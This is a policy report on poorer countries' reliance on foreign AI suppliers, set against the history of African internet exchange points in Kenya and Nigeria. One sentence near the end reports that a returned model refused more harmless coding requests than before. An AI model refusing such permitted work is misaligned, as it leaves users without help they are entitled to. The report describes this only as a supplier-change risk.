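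AI companies also refuse customers without any government telling them to. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking programmers' access from China and other places not on its published list of supported countries. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in April 2026, two months before Lutnick's letter. A change in terms can also shut out some buyers. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, so a health ministry barred by its country's law from storing that data abroad would have to choose a different model.

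Raising prices is the slowest way for a supplier to cut a country off. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the company's latest restricted model at $8 per million input tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word) and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, a helpline that answers 12,000 questions a day, as PROMPTS does, would pay about $240 a day, or nearly $90,000 a year, if each question used 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens. If that bill doubled, a rich country's health service could pay it, but a Kenyan charity might have to drop the model. Suppliers usually charge in dollars, so a fall in the local currency can raise the bill even when the supplier changes nothing.

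### Who gets the models that find the flaws

Selective access matters most for cybersecurity, because customers without access also face attackers. A model that finds unknown flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, since a defender can repair a flaw and an attacker can break in through it. Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to defenders and withheld it from everyone else. The project began in April with about 50 organisations. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the named partners as mainly American technology companies and banks.

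On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of the countries, citing the *Financial Times*. India is the only poorer country on the list, which also includes Australia, Japan, South Korea and ten others in Europe and elsewhere. Kenya belongs to the international network through which governments share information about AI risks, but is not on the list.

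Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives one reason for the pattern. The company chose organisations whose software matters to huge numbers of people, and estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million. A small country can hardly meet that standard on its own, since even an attack that disabled every bank in Ghana would affect about 35 million people.

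American concerns about China further limit who can get access. Semafor reported that US officials worried about Mythos going to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecoms company. If using Huawei equipment counts as such a link, many African phone operators would struggle to qualify.

Access has widened since. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), in August the company was still expanding Glasswing in collaboration with the US government, and it began offering Mythos 5 inside a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers see only the results and can't put questions to the model, which makes the product safer to sell widely. By late November Mythos 5.2 was open to vetted defenders who applied. But the scanner is for code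 that the customer owns, so a small bank that rents its main system from a foreign vendor has to hope that the vendor scans it. Cost is a smaller obstacle. A million lines of banking software might come to 10 million tokens, which would cost about $80 to read once, and a bank could afford even many passes.

Poorer countries get some of the protection indirectly. Glasswing's partners have found more than 10,000 serious flaws, many presumably in software used worldwide, and a repaired browser is as safe in Accra as in Boston. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which anyone can use. These benefits may not extend to local software, and FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide* (2026) finds it unclear whether any of them will reach the microfinance lenders, mobile-money operators and community banks that serve poor customers.

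Ghana had a serious cyberattack in late November. From 27 November, customers of four banks had trouble for several days with mobile banking and with USSD, the text menus that work on even the cheapest phones, according to *Cyber attacks paralyze digital services at several Ghanaian banks* (2026) in The New Statesman, a Ghanaian newspaper. allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026) reported that the central bank temporarily restricted mobile-money and bank transactions. Unlike the June order, this disruption measurably harmed ordinary people in a poorer country.

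AI's role is less certain. The governor of the Bank of Ghana spoke of "agent swarm" attacks, in which many AI agents work in parallel, but the bank did not confirm that the attackers had used AI. Its head of fintech later described AI agents searching for weaknesses and said that financial institutions had reported more than 200,000 attempted breaches in one day (The New Statesman's *Ghanaian banks report 200,000 daily cyberattack attempts* (2026)). That figure is weak evidence of AI use, because simple automated scanning has produced similarly large numbers for years. No public evidence links the attackers to a frontier model, and there is no way yet to know whether access to Mythos would have kept them out.

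Ogden (2026), in *(Don't Let Them Be) Too Small To Save*, expects many more such attacks. Nearly four in five adults worldwide now have a financial account, and the small lenders that serve the poorest hold accounts at larger banks, so an intruder can get from a small lender to a larger bank. AI tools have brought the cost of an attack close to zero. Ogden says there has been practically no response in poorer countries. Chatham House is more reserved, noting that experts disagree about the scale of the threat and that earlier fears of a global cyber catastrophe have faded.

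Better access to models might not be what a small bank needs first. Anthropic says the bottleneck is checking, disclosing and repairing flaws, because models now find them faster than people can deal with them. Ogden adds that many recent bank outages in rich countries came from rushed repairs that went wrong. A lender with two technicians could use Mythos to find several hundred flaws in its systems and still be little safer a month later.

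Time is still short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, and that window opens this month. Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, but Ghana's banks benefit only when a vendor issues a patch and someone in Accra installs it.

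## Why did African internet traffic go through Europe, and how did exchange points change that?

African internet providers have spent 25 years reducing an earlier kind of dependence, on foreign networks. In 2000, an email between two offices on the same Nairobi street often travelled to Europe or the United States and back, and Kenyan providers paid for the trip. Engineers call this tromboning because the route runs out and back like a trombone's slide. Internet exchange points (IXPs) remedied this by giving networks a shared site where they could hand traffic to each other directly.

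### Paid transit and free exchange

The internet consists of many separately owned networks. Customers of one provider, such as Kenya's Safaricom, expect to reach people on all the others. Jensen (2005), in *Interconnection costs*, describes two ways to connect these networks. Under transit, a provider pays a larger network to connect it to the rest of the internet. Under peering, two networks exchange traffic for free, but only traffic meant for each other's customers. If provider A peers with B, it can reach B's customers but not those of C, even if B also has a link to C. Nearly every provider therefore has to buy some transit.

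Large networks have little reason to peer with small ones, which means exchanging traffic for free, when they could charge them instead. The *Information Economy Report 2005*, from the UN's trade and development agency (UNCTAD), counted about 300 commercial long-distance networks, of which 50 carried nearly 95% of internet traffic. American companies ran nine of the ten best-connected networks. African providers were small and far away, so they paid larger networks to carry their traffic, a service called transit, and also paid for the link to reach those networks.

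Once a provider had bought that link, sending local traffic over it was easier than connecting directly to every rival. Kenya had 47 licensed providers at the end of 2000, and a separate line between each pair would have meant 47 × 46 ÷ 2 = 1,081 lines. *Assessment of the impact of Internet Exchange Points* (Kende and Hurpy, 2012) explains tromboning as the sum of these separate decisions. Each provider on its own found it cheaper to send domestic traffic abroad, but together they paid to carry a lot of it there unnecessarily.

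Traffic between neighbouring countries took the same detour. In 2010, a packet (one of the small pieces the internet splits a message into) went from Nairobi to Kigali, the capital of Rwanda, by way of Europe. The Internet Society, a non-profit that works on internet standards and promotes exchange points, describes this case as typical of the continent in *Unlocking Africa's Regional Interconnection* (2011). Rwanda's link to the outside world ran over cables through Uganda, Nairobi and the Kenyan port of Mombasa, so the packet left Nairobi for Europe and came back through Nairobi on its way to Kigali.

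The Internet Society blames the detour through Europe on routing habits from the years when Africa relied on satellites. A satellite link costs the same however far apart its two ends are on the ground. Jensen notes that a provider therefore gained nothing from a separate link to a neighbouring country, and could get a bulk price by adding that traffic to its existing link to Europe. Undersea cables reached East Africa in 2009 and 2010, which made distance matter again, but providers had not yet changed their routes. Many neighbouring countries also had no cable between them.

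### The Halfway Proposition

In 2002 Richard Bell, who chaired Kenya's association of internet providers, began a public campaign over what Africans paid to get online. He set out a plan in *The Halfway Proposition* (Bell, 2002), and AfrISPA, the association of African providers, presented it in Johannesburg that October.

Bell's main complaint was about traffic with rich countries. When a Kenyan emailed an American, the Kenyan provider paid the full price of the satellite link that carried both the message and the reply. Telephone companies had traditionally split the cost of an international call, and because rich countries made more of the calls, money flowed to poorer ones, but on the internet it flowed from poorer countries to rich ones.

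*Internet Users Ripped Off* (Salmon, 2002) reports how Bell estimated the loss at half a billion dollars a year. Africa's international links could carry about 1,000 megabits per second (Mbps), at $10,000 per Mbps per month, or $120 million a year in total. Bell reckoned that Africans would use ten times as much capacity if it were cheaper, which took the cost above $1 billion, and he assigned half of that to European and American networks. Most of the half-billion was therefore for capacity that Africa was not buying, at a price that Bell himself said kept people from buying it.

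A second estimate puts the cost of tromboning itself at $400 million a year. Southwood's 2004 presentation, *Creating national and regional IXPs*, describes this as money that left Africa to pay foreign carriers for traffic between African countries. IDRC's *Of Gateways and Gatekeepers* (2005), an account by one of the people who built Kenya's exchange, gives the same sum for national and regional traffic combined. Neither source shows how the figure was calculated. It is more than three times what Bell said all of Africa's international links cost in 2002, so it could be right only if capacity had risen enormously within two years. Jensen told Salmon that nobody really knew how much traffic passed between African countries. Tromboning did waste money, but the $400 million figure looks like a guess.

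Bell's opponents had some good arguments, and he listed several himself in *Hi Costs Of IP Bandwidth in Africa*. European networks pay to carry other people's traffic, and they had little reason to share Africa's costs while Africa had few websites that their customers wanted. Bell's prices also suggest that the transit fee was a small part of the problem. A 155 Mbps line within the United States cost $15,000 a month, while the same capacity by satellite cost $310,000, so even free American transit would have barely changed an African provider's bill. Jensen thought the largest cost was what the telephone monopoly in the provider's own country charged for the link.

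According to *International Internet Connectivity*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, AfrISPA wanted Africans to pool their traffic within Africa, first through exchange points and regional carriers and then through cables between countries. It did not ask for international regulation. Bell also hoped that pooled traffic would give Africa the bargaining power that Asian networks had gained when they grew large enough for American networks to build connections out to them at their own expense.

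### What an exchange point is

An exchange point can be a single room containing a switch, the same kind of device that connects the computers in an office. Each provider rents one line to the room and puts a router at the end of it, which chooses where each packet goes next. Kenya's 47 providers would have needed 47 lines, instead of the 1,081 needed to connect every pair directly.

Each provider's router then announces the internet addresses of its own customers, which shows the other routers what they can reach through the switch. Kenya's design added two "route reflectors", machines that collect these announcements and pass them to every member, so a new provider had to set up one connection instead of dozens. When a customer of provider A emails a customer of provider B, A's router finds the destination address among those announced and sends the packets across the switch. Packets for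 anywhere else still go out over A's paid international link. Members normally charge each other nothing for the traffic and split the cost of running the room.

An internet exchange point costs little to equip. Kenya's began with two switches, two route reflectors and 1,500 square feet on the top floor of a building in central Nairobi. Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, donated some of the hardware, and Britain's aid department gave a small grant. In a statement published in December 2000 by IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, the providers' association TESPOK said each founding provider had spent about 250,000 to 300,000 shillings ($3,000 to $4,000). That was roughly the monthly price of the slowest international line, $3,375. A local line of the same speed cost $200.

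TESPOK said the technical, financial and logistical work made up only 10% of the job. The other 90% was "social engineering", meaning persuading competitors to cooperate, which took more than two years.

### How Kenya's exchange opened, closed and reopened

Kenyan providers first discussed a local exchange in 1997. The following year the state telephone company launched Jambonet, a national gateway that cut the price of international access by more than half, but most traffic between Kenyan providers still left the country. In June 1999 a Kenyan engineer attended an Internet Society workshop in California, where he learned how to design and run an exchange, and he taught the others when he got home.

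The Kenyan providers then had to agree on where to put the exchange point. Telkom Kenya, the state company, already had lines to every provider but refused to host it. The University of Nairobi was another option, but its frequent student riots might have interrupted the service. Two providers offered their own offices, but the others did not trust a competitor with their traffic. The providers therefore rented a room that none of them owned.

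The Kenya Internet Exchange Point (KIXP) went live in late November 2000 with four providers. By TESPOK's account, the telecoms regulator had assured its chairman that the exchange needed no licence. Telkom Kenya complained that KIXP did need one and that it infringed the company's exclusive right to carry international traffic, even though the exchange was built to keep traffic inside Kenya. On 7 December the regulator ordered KIXP to close at once. In the same letter, it instructed Telkom Kenya to disconnect the providers' lines and to supply the local email service itself.

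The providers took the case to an appeals tribunal. They argued mainly that the exchange was technically the same as an office network, so if KIXP needed a licence, every company and school with linked computers was breaking the law. In response, the regulator phoned TESPOK's chairman and suggested a settlement. The providers formed a company, KIXP Limited, which applied for a licence and got one in late 2001, making Kenya the first country to license an exchange point. According to AfNOG's *KIXP Online!*, an announcement to the mailing list of African network operators, the exchange went live again on 14 February 2002 with three providers, and ten had applied for connections.

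Equipment worth a few thousand dollars per member had therefore stood idle for 14 months. TESPOK argued that Telkom Kenya had nothing to fear, because each provider would rent an extra local line and keep its international one. That may have been true in the short run, since providers competed on the speed of their international links. But Telkom Kenya charged 17 times as much for an international line as for a local one, so it had good reason to worry about anything that slowed the growth of international traffic. Nearly all these details come from the providers, and Telkom Kenya might give a different account.

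### What the exchanges saved

The Internet Society commissioned Kende and Hurpy to measure the benefits of the Kenyan exchange and its Nigerian counterpart, IXPN. They surveyed and interviewed providers and other users in both countries, promising confidentiality, and compared the results with other African countries. Eight years later, *Anchoring the African Internet Ecosystem* (Kende, 2020) repeated the study for the Internet Society, which helps to build exchanges and wanted both studies to encourage more of them. The Internet Society also chose two of Africa's most successful exchanges, so the results show what an exchange can do when things go well.

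The drop in delay is the most solid finding, because delay depends largely on distance. Kenyan providers reported that a round trip to another Kenyan network took 200 to 600 milliseconds without the exchange and 2 to 10 milliseconds with it. In Nigeria, delays fell from 200–400 milliseconds to 2–10. Delays above 300 milliseconds often spoil internet phone calls, because the speakers keep interrupting each other.

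An exchange point's annual saving is the traffic that passes through it multiplied by what providers would have paid to send that traffic abroad. For Kenya in 2020, that is about 20,000 Mbps × $25 × 12 months = $6 million. For Nigeria, it is 125,000 Mbps × $27 × 12 months = $40.5 million. The fee for connecting to the exchange, about 45 cents per Mbps per month, barely reduces these savings.

| | Kenya, 2012 | Kenya, 2020 | Nigeria, 2012 | Nigeria, 2020 |
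|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak traffic (1 Gbps = 1,000 Mbps) | 1 Gbps | 19 Gbps | 0.3 Gbps | 125 Gbps |
| Transit price per Mbps per month | $120 | $25.53 | $300 | $27.45 |
| Saving per year | $1.44 million | $6 million | $1.08 million | $40 million |
| Share of traffic that is local | about 30% | about 70% | about 30% | about 70% |

The 2012 price for Kenya was one experienced observer's estimate of an average. Kende and Hurpy collected quotes from wholesale buyers that ranged from $90 to $250, so the saving could have been between $1.1 million and $3 million. The Nigerian price is inferred from the published saving.

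Kenya's traffic grew almost twentyfold between the studies, but the exchange's saving only quadrupled, because competition from new undersea cables had made transit much cheaper. Each Mbps that still went abroad cost about $95 a month less than in 2012, while the exchange saved about $25 a month on each Mbps that stayed in Kenya. The cables lowered Kenyan providers' costs for traffic with the rest of the world, which no exchange could do.

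The calculation probably overstates the savings in Nigeria. It applies the price of a 1 Gbps connection to 125 Gbps of traffic, and a buyer that large would get a discount. People would also have watched fewer videos over a slow, expensive link to London, so providers would not have bought that much transit. In Kenya, the savings may be understated. Kende notes that large networks in Nairobi often run cables directly to each other within the same building, and the total excludes this traffic. When two Kenyan providers exchange traffic, both also avoid a transit bill, one for sending and one for receiving.

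Either way, the sums are modest. For roughly 50 million Kenyans, $6 million a year is about 12 cents each. Faster service probably benefited ordinary users more.

The rise in local traffic from 30% to 70% is approximate, and the starting point is uncertain. Muhammed Rudman, who runs the Nigerian exchange, recalled in 2025 that only about 1% of traffic had been local 15 years earlier. Most of the increase came from caches, which hold local copies of material that foreign companies such as Google and Facebook control, rather than from Kenyans and Nigerians sending more data within their own countries.

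### Why these two exchanges grew

Providers that use an exchange rely on an organisation that also serves their competitors, so trust in its management is very important. Each exchange had the same chief executive in 2020 as in 2012, Fiona Asonga in Kenya and Rudman in Nigeria, and each answered to a board of members. Nigerian providers told Kende that Rudman's steady leadership had helped.

Location matters for a similar reason. Both exchanges put their equipment in carrier-neutral data centres, where any telecoms company can bring in its cables on equal terms. Kenya had one such data centre in 2012 and six by 2020. These data centres usually give the exchange free space because its presence attracts paying tenants.

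Both exchanges also had to abandon a founding rule that every member peer with every other member. Route reflectors made this simple, and it suited a small group of similar companies, but it put off the largest providers. They sell transit to smaller networks, and they can't keep selling it to a company that is entitled to swap traffic with them for free. Speakers at the Internet Society's 2010 forum in Nairobi had already warned that exchanges with this rule were less likely to succeed. Nigeria dropped it in 2019, and Kenya had done so by 2020. Membership grew once networks could choose their partners.

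Regulators also relaxed their rules. Kenya still requires an exchange to have a licence, but attaches few conditions, and in 2020 it licensed a competitor, Asteroid, which charged $120 a month for a connection that cost $450 at KIXP. In 2018 Nigeria stopped requiring networks to have a Nigerian licence to join an exchange, so providers from neighbouring countries could connect.

Kende studied only successful exchanges, so his work can't show whether failed ones lacked these advantages. Failed exchanges certainly exist. In June 2026 the Internet Society published a post about "zombie" exchanges that run on autopilot, with little investment and few new members.

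The same organisation runs exchange sites in four Nigerian cities, but in early 2020 peak traffic was 125 Gbps in Lagos, 0.59 in Abuja, 0.06 in Kano and zero in Port Harcourt. Good governance could not make up for the other cities' disadvantages. The undersea cables land in Lagos, and foreign companies put their equipment there. One provider told Kende that a link from Lagos to Abuja cost twice as much as one from Lagos to London.

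### The traffic goals

In 2010 the Internet Society set a goal of making 80% of African internet traffic locally accessible by 2020. Kenya and Nigeria came fairly close, at about 70%. South Africa exceeded 80%, according to *The 50/50 Vision for Internet Traffic*, a presentation by Millogo, an Internet Society manager. The continent missed the goal by a wide margin, and Ecofin Agency, an African business news service, called the target "far from reach".

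The Internet Society then adopted an easier goal of keeping 50% of traffic local by 2025. With four months left, ThisDay's *Nigeria's AFPIF Moment* (2025) reported that most of the continent was still below 30% and that almost 70% of African traffic went abroad. The article is a Nigerian newspaper commentary promoting an industry conference, so its figures are rough, but the gap is too large to be a rounding error, and most countries almost certainly missed this goal too.

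Individual exchanges have kept growing. Traffic at Nigeria's exchange passed 1,000 Gbps in April 2025, eight times its 2020 peak. Internet Society Pulse's data page *Kenya Internet Exchange Point* lists 125 members in Nairobi in April 2026, up from about 50 in 2020. *How Local Peering Is Strengthening Africa's Internet* (Aguiar, 2026) describes new or expanded exchanges in Benin, Malawi, Rwanda and Madagascar. Malawi's new exchange in Lilongwe opened with five members. Benin's opened in Cotonou at the end of 2024 with four, as many as Nairobi's had in 2000.

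## Which lessons of the internet exchange points apply to AI?

The internet exchange points show what a remedy can leave undone, but they offer little guidance on how a country might get AI of its own. They kept local traffic at home, but much of that traffic is now foreign companies' content served from foreign-owned machines. They also solved an easier problem, since Kenya's internet providers already served the people at both ends of every local email and lacked only a cheap place to connect. A Kenyan ministry that wants a frontier model, by contrast, has to get it from abroad.

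### Foreign content on local machines

In October 2019 the Kenyan runner Eliud Kipchoge ran the marathon distance in under two hours in Vienna, and millions of Kenyans could watch on YouTube. Kende explains that YouTube brought the stream to its own equipment in Kenya and passed it to local providers through the Kenyan exchange. The traffic through the exchange counts as local, although the race was in Austria and YouTube belongs to Google.

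Foreign companies use two kinds of equipment to serve traffic locally. A cache stores copies of content that doesn't change, such as films. The company can fill it overnight, or the cache can save a copy for later viewers when someone first requests a film. A point of presence is a site on the company's own network, and it also handles traffic that can't be stored in advance, such as messages and video calls. One large content company gave Kende its figures for 2018 and 2019. After it installed points of presence in Kenya and Nigeria, the share of its traffic served locally rose from zero to 80% in both countries in slightly more than six months. Its monthly traffic also grew by nearly 160% in Kenya and 140% in Nigeria over the following year, partly because people use a faster service more.

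In 2002 Richard Bell hoped that pooled African traffic would draw foreign networks to Africa at their own expense, and to some degree it did. A company with a point of presence there arranges and pays for its own link, but an internet provider that keeps a cache on its premises often still pays for the international capacity that fills it.

Muhammed Rudman, who runs Nigeria's internet exchange, says that 60 to 70% of the country's traffic now stays in Nigeria, and he credits Google, Meta, TikTok, Microsoft and Amazon (Nairametrics, *IXPN*, 2026). But about 80% of sites with Nigerian .ng addresses are still hosted abroad. Kende attributes this to the scale of foreign hosts, which makes them cheaper. A Nigerian newspaper saves money by renting a server in Europe, but Nigerian internet providers then pay to bring its pages back.

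Peak traffic at Nigeria's internet exchange doubled to 2,000 Gbps in the 11 months to March 2026, driven by foreign companies' caches, according to tech.africa's *IXPN doubles peak traffic to over 2 Tbps*. The caches gave Nigerians cheaper and faster video, but the same few companies decide what the caches hold and whether they stay. *The Central Problem with Distributed Content* (Vermeulen, Salamatian and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google, Netflix, Meta and Akamai keep servers inside thousands of providers' networks worldwide, and that many providers put several companies' servers in the same place. One fault there could interrupt several popular services at once.

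### Why 30% and 70% can both be right

The most sceptical recent study is *A Call to Arms* (Wurah, Anya and Benson, 2025), which examines how much traffic still left Africa after the number of exchanges there had grown by 600% in ten years. It combines Cloudflare's record of outages, a test of where each country's 1,000 most popular websites are served from, statistics on which machines look up website names, and route measurements from RIPE Atlas, a network of small devices that volunteers plug into their internet connections.

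Wurah and colleagues traced routes between pairs of these devices in Africa over three days in March 2025, listing the machines that packets passed through on the way. Only about 10% of the routes crossed an exchange point. Central Africa had the highest share, at 55%, and North Africa was missing because no exchanges there showed up in the data. Many routes still went through Europe. The researchers attribute only 40% of these detours to the largest international carriers and to European exchanges, and much of the rest to a shortage of mid-sized African carriers, which leaves providers buying from European ones.

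That 10% is probably too low. When the same researchers put their own device on a network in Kigali, they detected 14 exchanges that the RIPE Atlas approach had missed. RIPE Atlas also covers few mobile networks, which Rudman says are how 99.5% of Nigerian users get online. The figure counts every trace between two devices equally, however much traffic the route carries, and it excludes videos sent from a cache in Lagos to a phone in Lagos.

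The study found that about 30% of the popular websites it measured were local to Africa. The 70% for Kenya and Nigeria measures something different, the share of traffic by volume. *Towards Measuring Content Locality* (Madeley, Phokeer and colleagues, 2024) explains the website method. Researchers take the 1,000 most popular sites in each country from Google's browser data, remove censored ones, connect from inside the country, and locate the server or cache that answers. YouTube and a small newspaper each count as one site. The Internet Society uses this method because providers rarely publish their traffic volumes.

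Nigeria has figures of both kinds. Internet Society's *IXP Tracker* (2026) shows that 23% of its 1,000 most-visited sites were available from a server or cache inside the country in July. If those 23% carry 70% of the traffic, the average local site must carry

$$\frac{0.70/0.23}{0.30/0.77} \approx 7.8$$

times as much as the average foreign one, or about 5 times at Rudman's lower figure of 60%. That is easy to believe if the local group includes YouTube and the other group is mostly text. The sum is rough, since traffic also includes phone apps and less popular sites.

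The two figures also cover different places. Kenya and Nigeria have two of the continent's best exchanges, while the 30% is for Africa as a whole. Thodi's *Beyond the Homepage* narrows the gap by counting everything a browser downloads from each page, including advertisements and video players, and weighting it by size. By this measure, South Africa gets 66% of its web content from inside the country, Tanzania 10% and Malawi 3%. Malawi gets another 62% from elsewhere in the region, mostly South Africa, so its traffic has largely shifted from Europe to other countries in the region.

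Website counts are sensitive to method, though. The Internet Society put the local share of Kenya's popular websites at 60% in 2024 and, on its country page (2026), at 29% in May 2026. The drop more likely reflects a change in how it counts than nearly a third of those websites moving abroad. A target of 100% isn't sensible either, since Europe averaged 40% in Madeley and colleagues' first results, and Africa 13%.

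### The cable cuts of 2024

On 14 March 2024, four undersea cables connecting West Africa to Europe failed off Côte d'Ivoire within five and a half hours. The likely cause was an undersea landslide in the Trou sans Fond canyon, according to Madory's *East Africa Struck by More Submarine Cable Woes*. MainOne, which operates one of the cables, ruled out ships' anchors and fishing because the break was about 3 km down, Africa Bandwidth Maps reports. Thirteen countries lost some or nearly all of their connection. Some, such as The Gambia, recovered within about half an hour, but Liberia was still cut off after 12 hours. Ships finished the last repair on 10 May.

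The exchange points kept working, and people could still reach the services connected to them. The Internet Society's *2024 West Africa Submarine Cable Outage Report* (2024) describes how operators rerouted traffic over land to Google's newer Equiano cable, which does not land in Côte d'Ivoire. Foreign cloud services did worse. Microsoft's South African data centres lost capacity, and people in African countries not directly affected by the cable cuts could not use Teams or Office 365 until Microsoft rerouted its traffic later that day.

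Ghana's government reported that the outage also disrupted bank transactions and digital payments for water and electricity. Madeley and colleagues write that some people in the region were left without power because they could not pay for it online, even though the power stations did not depend on links to Europe.

One reason a local service can fail in this way is name lookup. When someone types a name, such as their bank's, the phone must ask a machine called a resolver for the matching numerical address before it can connect. Slides in AfPIF's *Analyzing Collateral Impact of Cable Cuts in Africa* (2024), from an industry forum on African interconnection, describe these two steps. If the resolver is in Europe and the cable is down, a phone in Accra cannot find a server across the street. Wurah and colleagues found that many African networks use resolvers in other countries or ones that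 cloud companies run, often in South Africa. Providers outsource lookup to save money.

The study infers from the resolvers' locations that lookups failed during the cuts, but it does not count the failures. In the clearest recorded case, which is slightly different, MainOne kept the servers that hold its website's address inside its own network. *Undersea cable failures cause Internet disruptions for multiple African countries* (Tomé and Belson, 2024) reports that when part of that network dropped off the internet, the website could not be reached for several hours. Moving lookups home would therefore help only if the servers could be reached by more than one path.

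Two months later the SEACOM and EASSy cables broke off the coast between South Africa and Mozambique, probably because of a dragging anchor. Traffic at the exchanges in Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo fell by several Gbps, according to the Internet Society's *2024 East Africa Submarine Cable Outage Report* (2024). The caches were still running but could not fetch new content from their owners, and users in Uganda had trouble with social media and online lessons. Chege notes in *What Can We Learn From Africa's Multiple Submarine Cable Outages?* that most local traffic kept flowing. Kenya's Safaricom fared fairly well because it could switch to China Telecom's network.

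### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The exchange points worked because the sender and the receiver were both already in the country, and connecting them was cheap once rivals agreed to cooperate. Neither condition holds for a frontier model, which exists only on its developer's machines and which Kenyan companies could not produce just by cooperating.

Peering also depends on each side having something the other wants, which for internet providers is access to customers. The health ministries of Kenya and Uganda have no such trade in AI, because neither has a strong model to offer. The nearest thing they have is data. For example, Jacaranda's million health questions and answers could help a Tanzanian programme train a Swahili model, provided the mothers' privacy was protected.

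Another difference is that video used so much bandwidth that providers and content companies both gained from moving it closer to viewers, whereas text-based AI uses too little to give anyone that reason to move it. If PROMPTS sent its 12,000 daily questions to a foreign model, at 1,300 tokens for each question and answer and about four characters per token, it would transfer some 62 megabytes a day, an average of roughly 0.006 Mbps. At the 2020 Kenyan transit price of about $25 per Mbps per month, that would cost 15 cents a month, or perhaps $1.50 if traffic bunches at busy hours. The model itself would cost over $7,000 a month at the prices for Anthropic's latest restricted model.

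Speed is a better reason, but only for some uses. A detour of a few hundred milliseconds through Europe hardly matters for a written answer, which takes a model several seconds to produce, but it does matter in a spoken conversation. Speakers on an industry panel in Capacity's *The role of interconnection in the region's digital transformation* (2026) expect AI providers to move inference closer to users for reasons like this, and think exchange points will then matter a great deal. Barbosa (2026), in *Africa is online*, argues that African countries cannot build AI services on networks that send their data through another continent and back. Most of these people work for companies that run exchanges or data centres. Barbosa, who works for the exchange operator DE-CIX, also recommends Lisbon as a bridge for African networks, which would shorten the detour through Europe but not remove it.

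Each part of the internet still has a rough counterpart in AI:

| Part of the internet | What it does | Closest AI counterpart | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | Carries traffic abroad for a fee | Hosted access to a foreign model | The seller makes the answer as well as delivering it, and most of the price is for computing |
| Cache | Keeps a foreign company's content in the country | A copy of a model on machines that a foreign company runs in the country | A cache can replay a video, but a model must compute each new answer on costly chips |
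| Name lookup | Finds the address of a site | The check of a login, licence or payment before the model responds | Any provider can run a resolver, but only the seller can approve an account |
| Exchange point | Lets local networks swap traffic | A data centre that several institutions or countries share | The members share a bill and have no models to swap |

The row on caches is the most useful for governments, because suppliers already sell something like it. If a foreign company installed its model in Nairobi, answers would arrive faster and the data would stay nearby, much as with YouTube's equipment for Kipchoge's race, but the company would still own the model and decide when to change it. A model has one advantage over a cache, because it keeps working without fresh content. A ministry that holds the weights could therefore go on using them through a long cable cut, though the model's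 knowledge would slowly go out of date.

### Three tests for any remedy

The history of internet exchange points suggests three questions about any plan to reduce dependence on foreign AI. Would the system keep working if the foreign link failed? Who could change or withdraw it? Which hidden parts would still be foreign?

Access to foreign AI can fail because cables break, as they did in March 2024, or because a supplier closes accounts, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026 while every cable was working. A data centre in Nairobi run by an American company could survive a cable break but fail if the company had to close accounts. A Kenyan service that rents AI chips from a big cloud provider in South Africa is more exposed to a cable break, because Kenya relied mainly on the SEACOM and EASSy cables to reach the clouds there. A ministry can test its own dependence by disconnecting the foreign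 supplier for a day and counting how many questions still get an answer and how many urgent messages still reach a nurse.

A backup helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as what it is meant to replace. Ghana required its mobile companies to keep backup connections but did not require them to use different routes, and in March 2024 the cables it relied on failed in the same canyon. Similarly, a government that signs with both Amazon and Microsoft has two suppliers under the same country's law. The June order named only Anthropic, so a second American supplier would have been enough in that case. But later that month the White House also asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, so the risks of losing access to different American suppliers are not independent.

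The foreign companies that own the content in caches can remove them, but the exchanges themselves were under domestic control. That did not always protect them. Kenya's regulator shut KIXP for 14 months at the request of the state telephone company. Bringing an AI system home would also give local institutions the power to shut it down, and a local rival or an irritated ministry may be quicker to do so than a company in California. Nigeria's and Kenya's exchanges lasted because their members controlled the boards, and a shared AI system would need some similar protection.

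Changes to a model are harder to notice than its withdrawal. A cached film stays the same, but the provider of a hosted model can change how it answers overnight. When Fable 5 came back in July, it refused more harmless coding requests than before. Buyers who can't keep an old version need at least to know when the supplier has replaced it.

Finding the hidden foreign parts of an AI service takes the sort of check that Thodi ran on websites. A Kenyan news page can come from a server in Nairobi while its advertisements and video player come from Europe or the United States, and a check of the homepage alone would miss them. An engineer could check an AI service by recording every outside machine it contacts while answering one question. The list might include a licence server, a speech-recognition service or a safety filter that the supplier runs elsewhere. Losing any of these could stop the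 model from working, even if its weights are stored locally.

Some hidden dependencies lie outside the AI. Zhao and Samey built a model that South Africa's MomConnect could run itself, and someone checking the model would find little to worry about. But much of MomConnect's traffic arrives through WhatsApp, and if Meta suspended the programme's account, many urgent messages would never reach the model. Text messages would be slower and clumsier, but they travel over South African networks, and PROMPTS already uses text messages in Kenya.

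## Can a national AI programme reduce dependence?

A national AI programme can give a country its own models and data-centre operators, but the country will still rely on foreign chips. India has the most complete programme of any poorer country. It subsidises the use of more than 38,000 AI chips and has paid for models that Indian engineers trained from scratch. Yet in November 2026, India's best-known model developer began selling access to Chinese models as well. Smaller states have mostly adapted a foreign model or bought a package that a foreign company calls "sovereign".

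### India's chips

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion over five years, then worth about $1.25 billion. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 40% of the budget goes on compute. The government does not own most of the mission's chips. Indian companies, including arms of the Reliance and Tata groups, install them in their own data centres and bid to rent them out. The government pays part of the rent for the start-ups, researchers and public bodies it approves.

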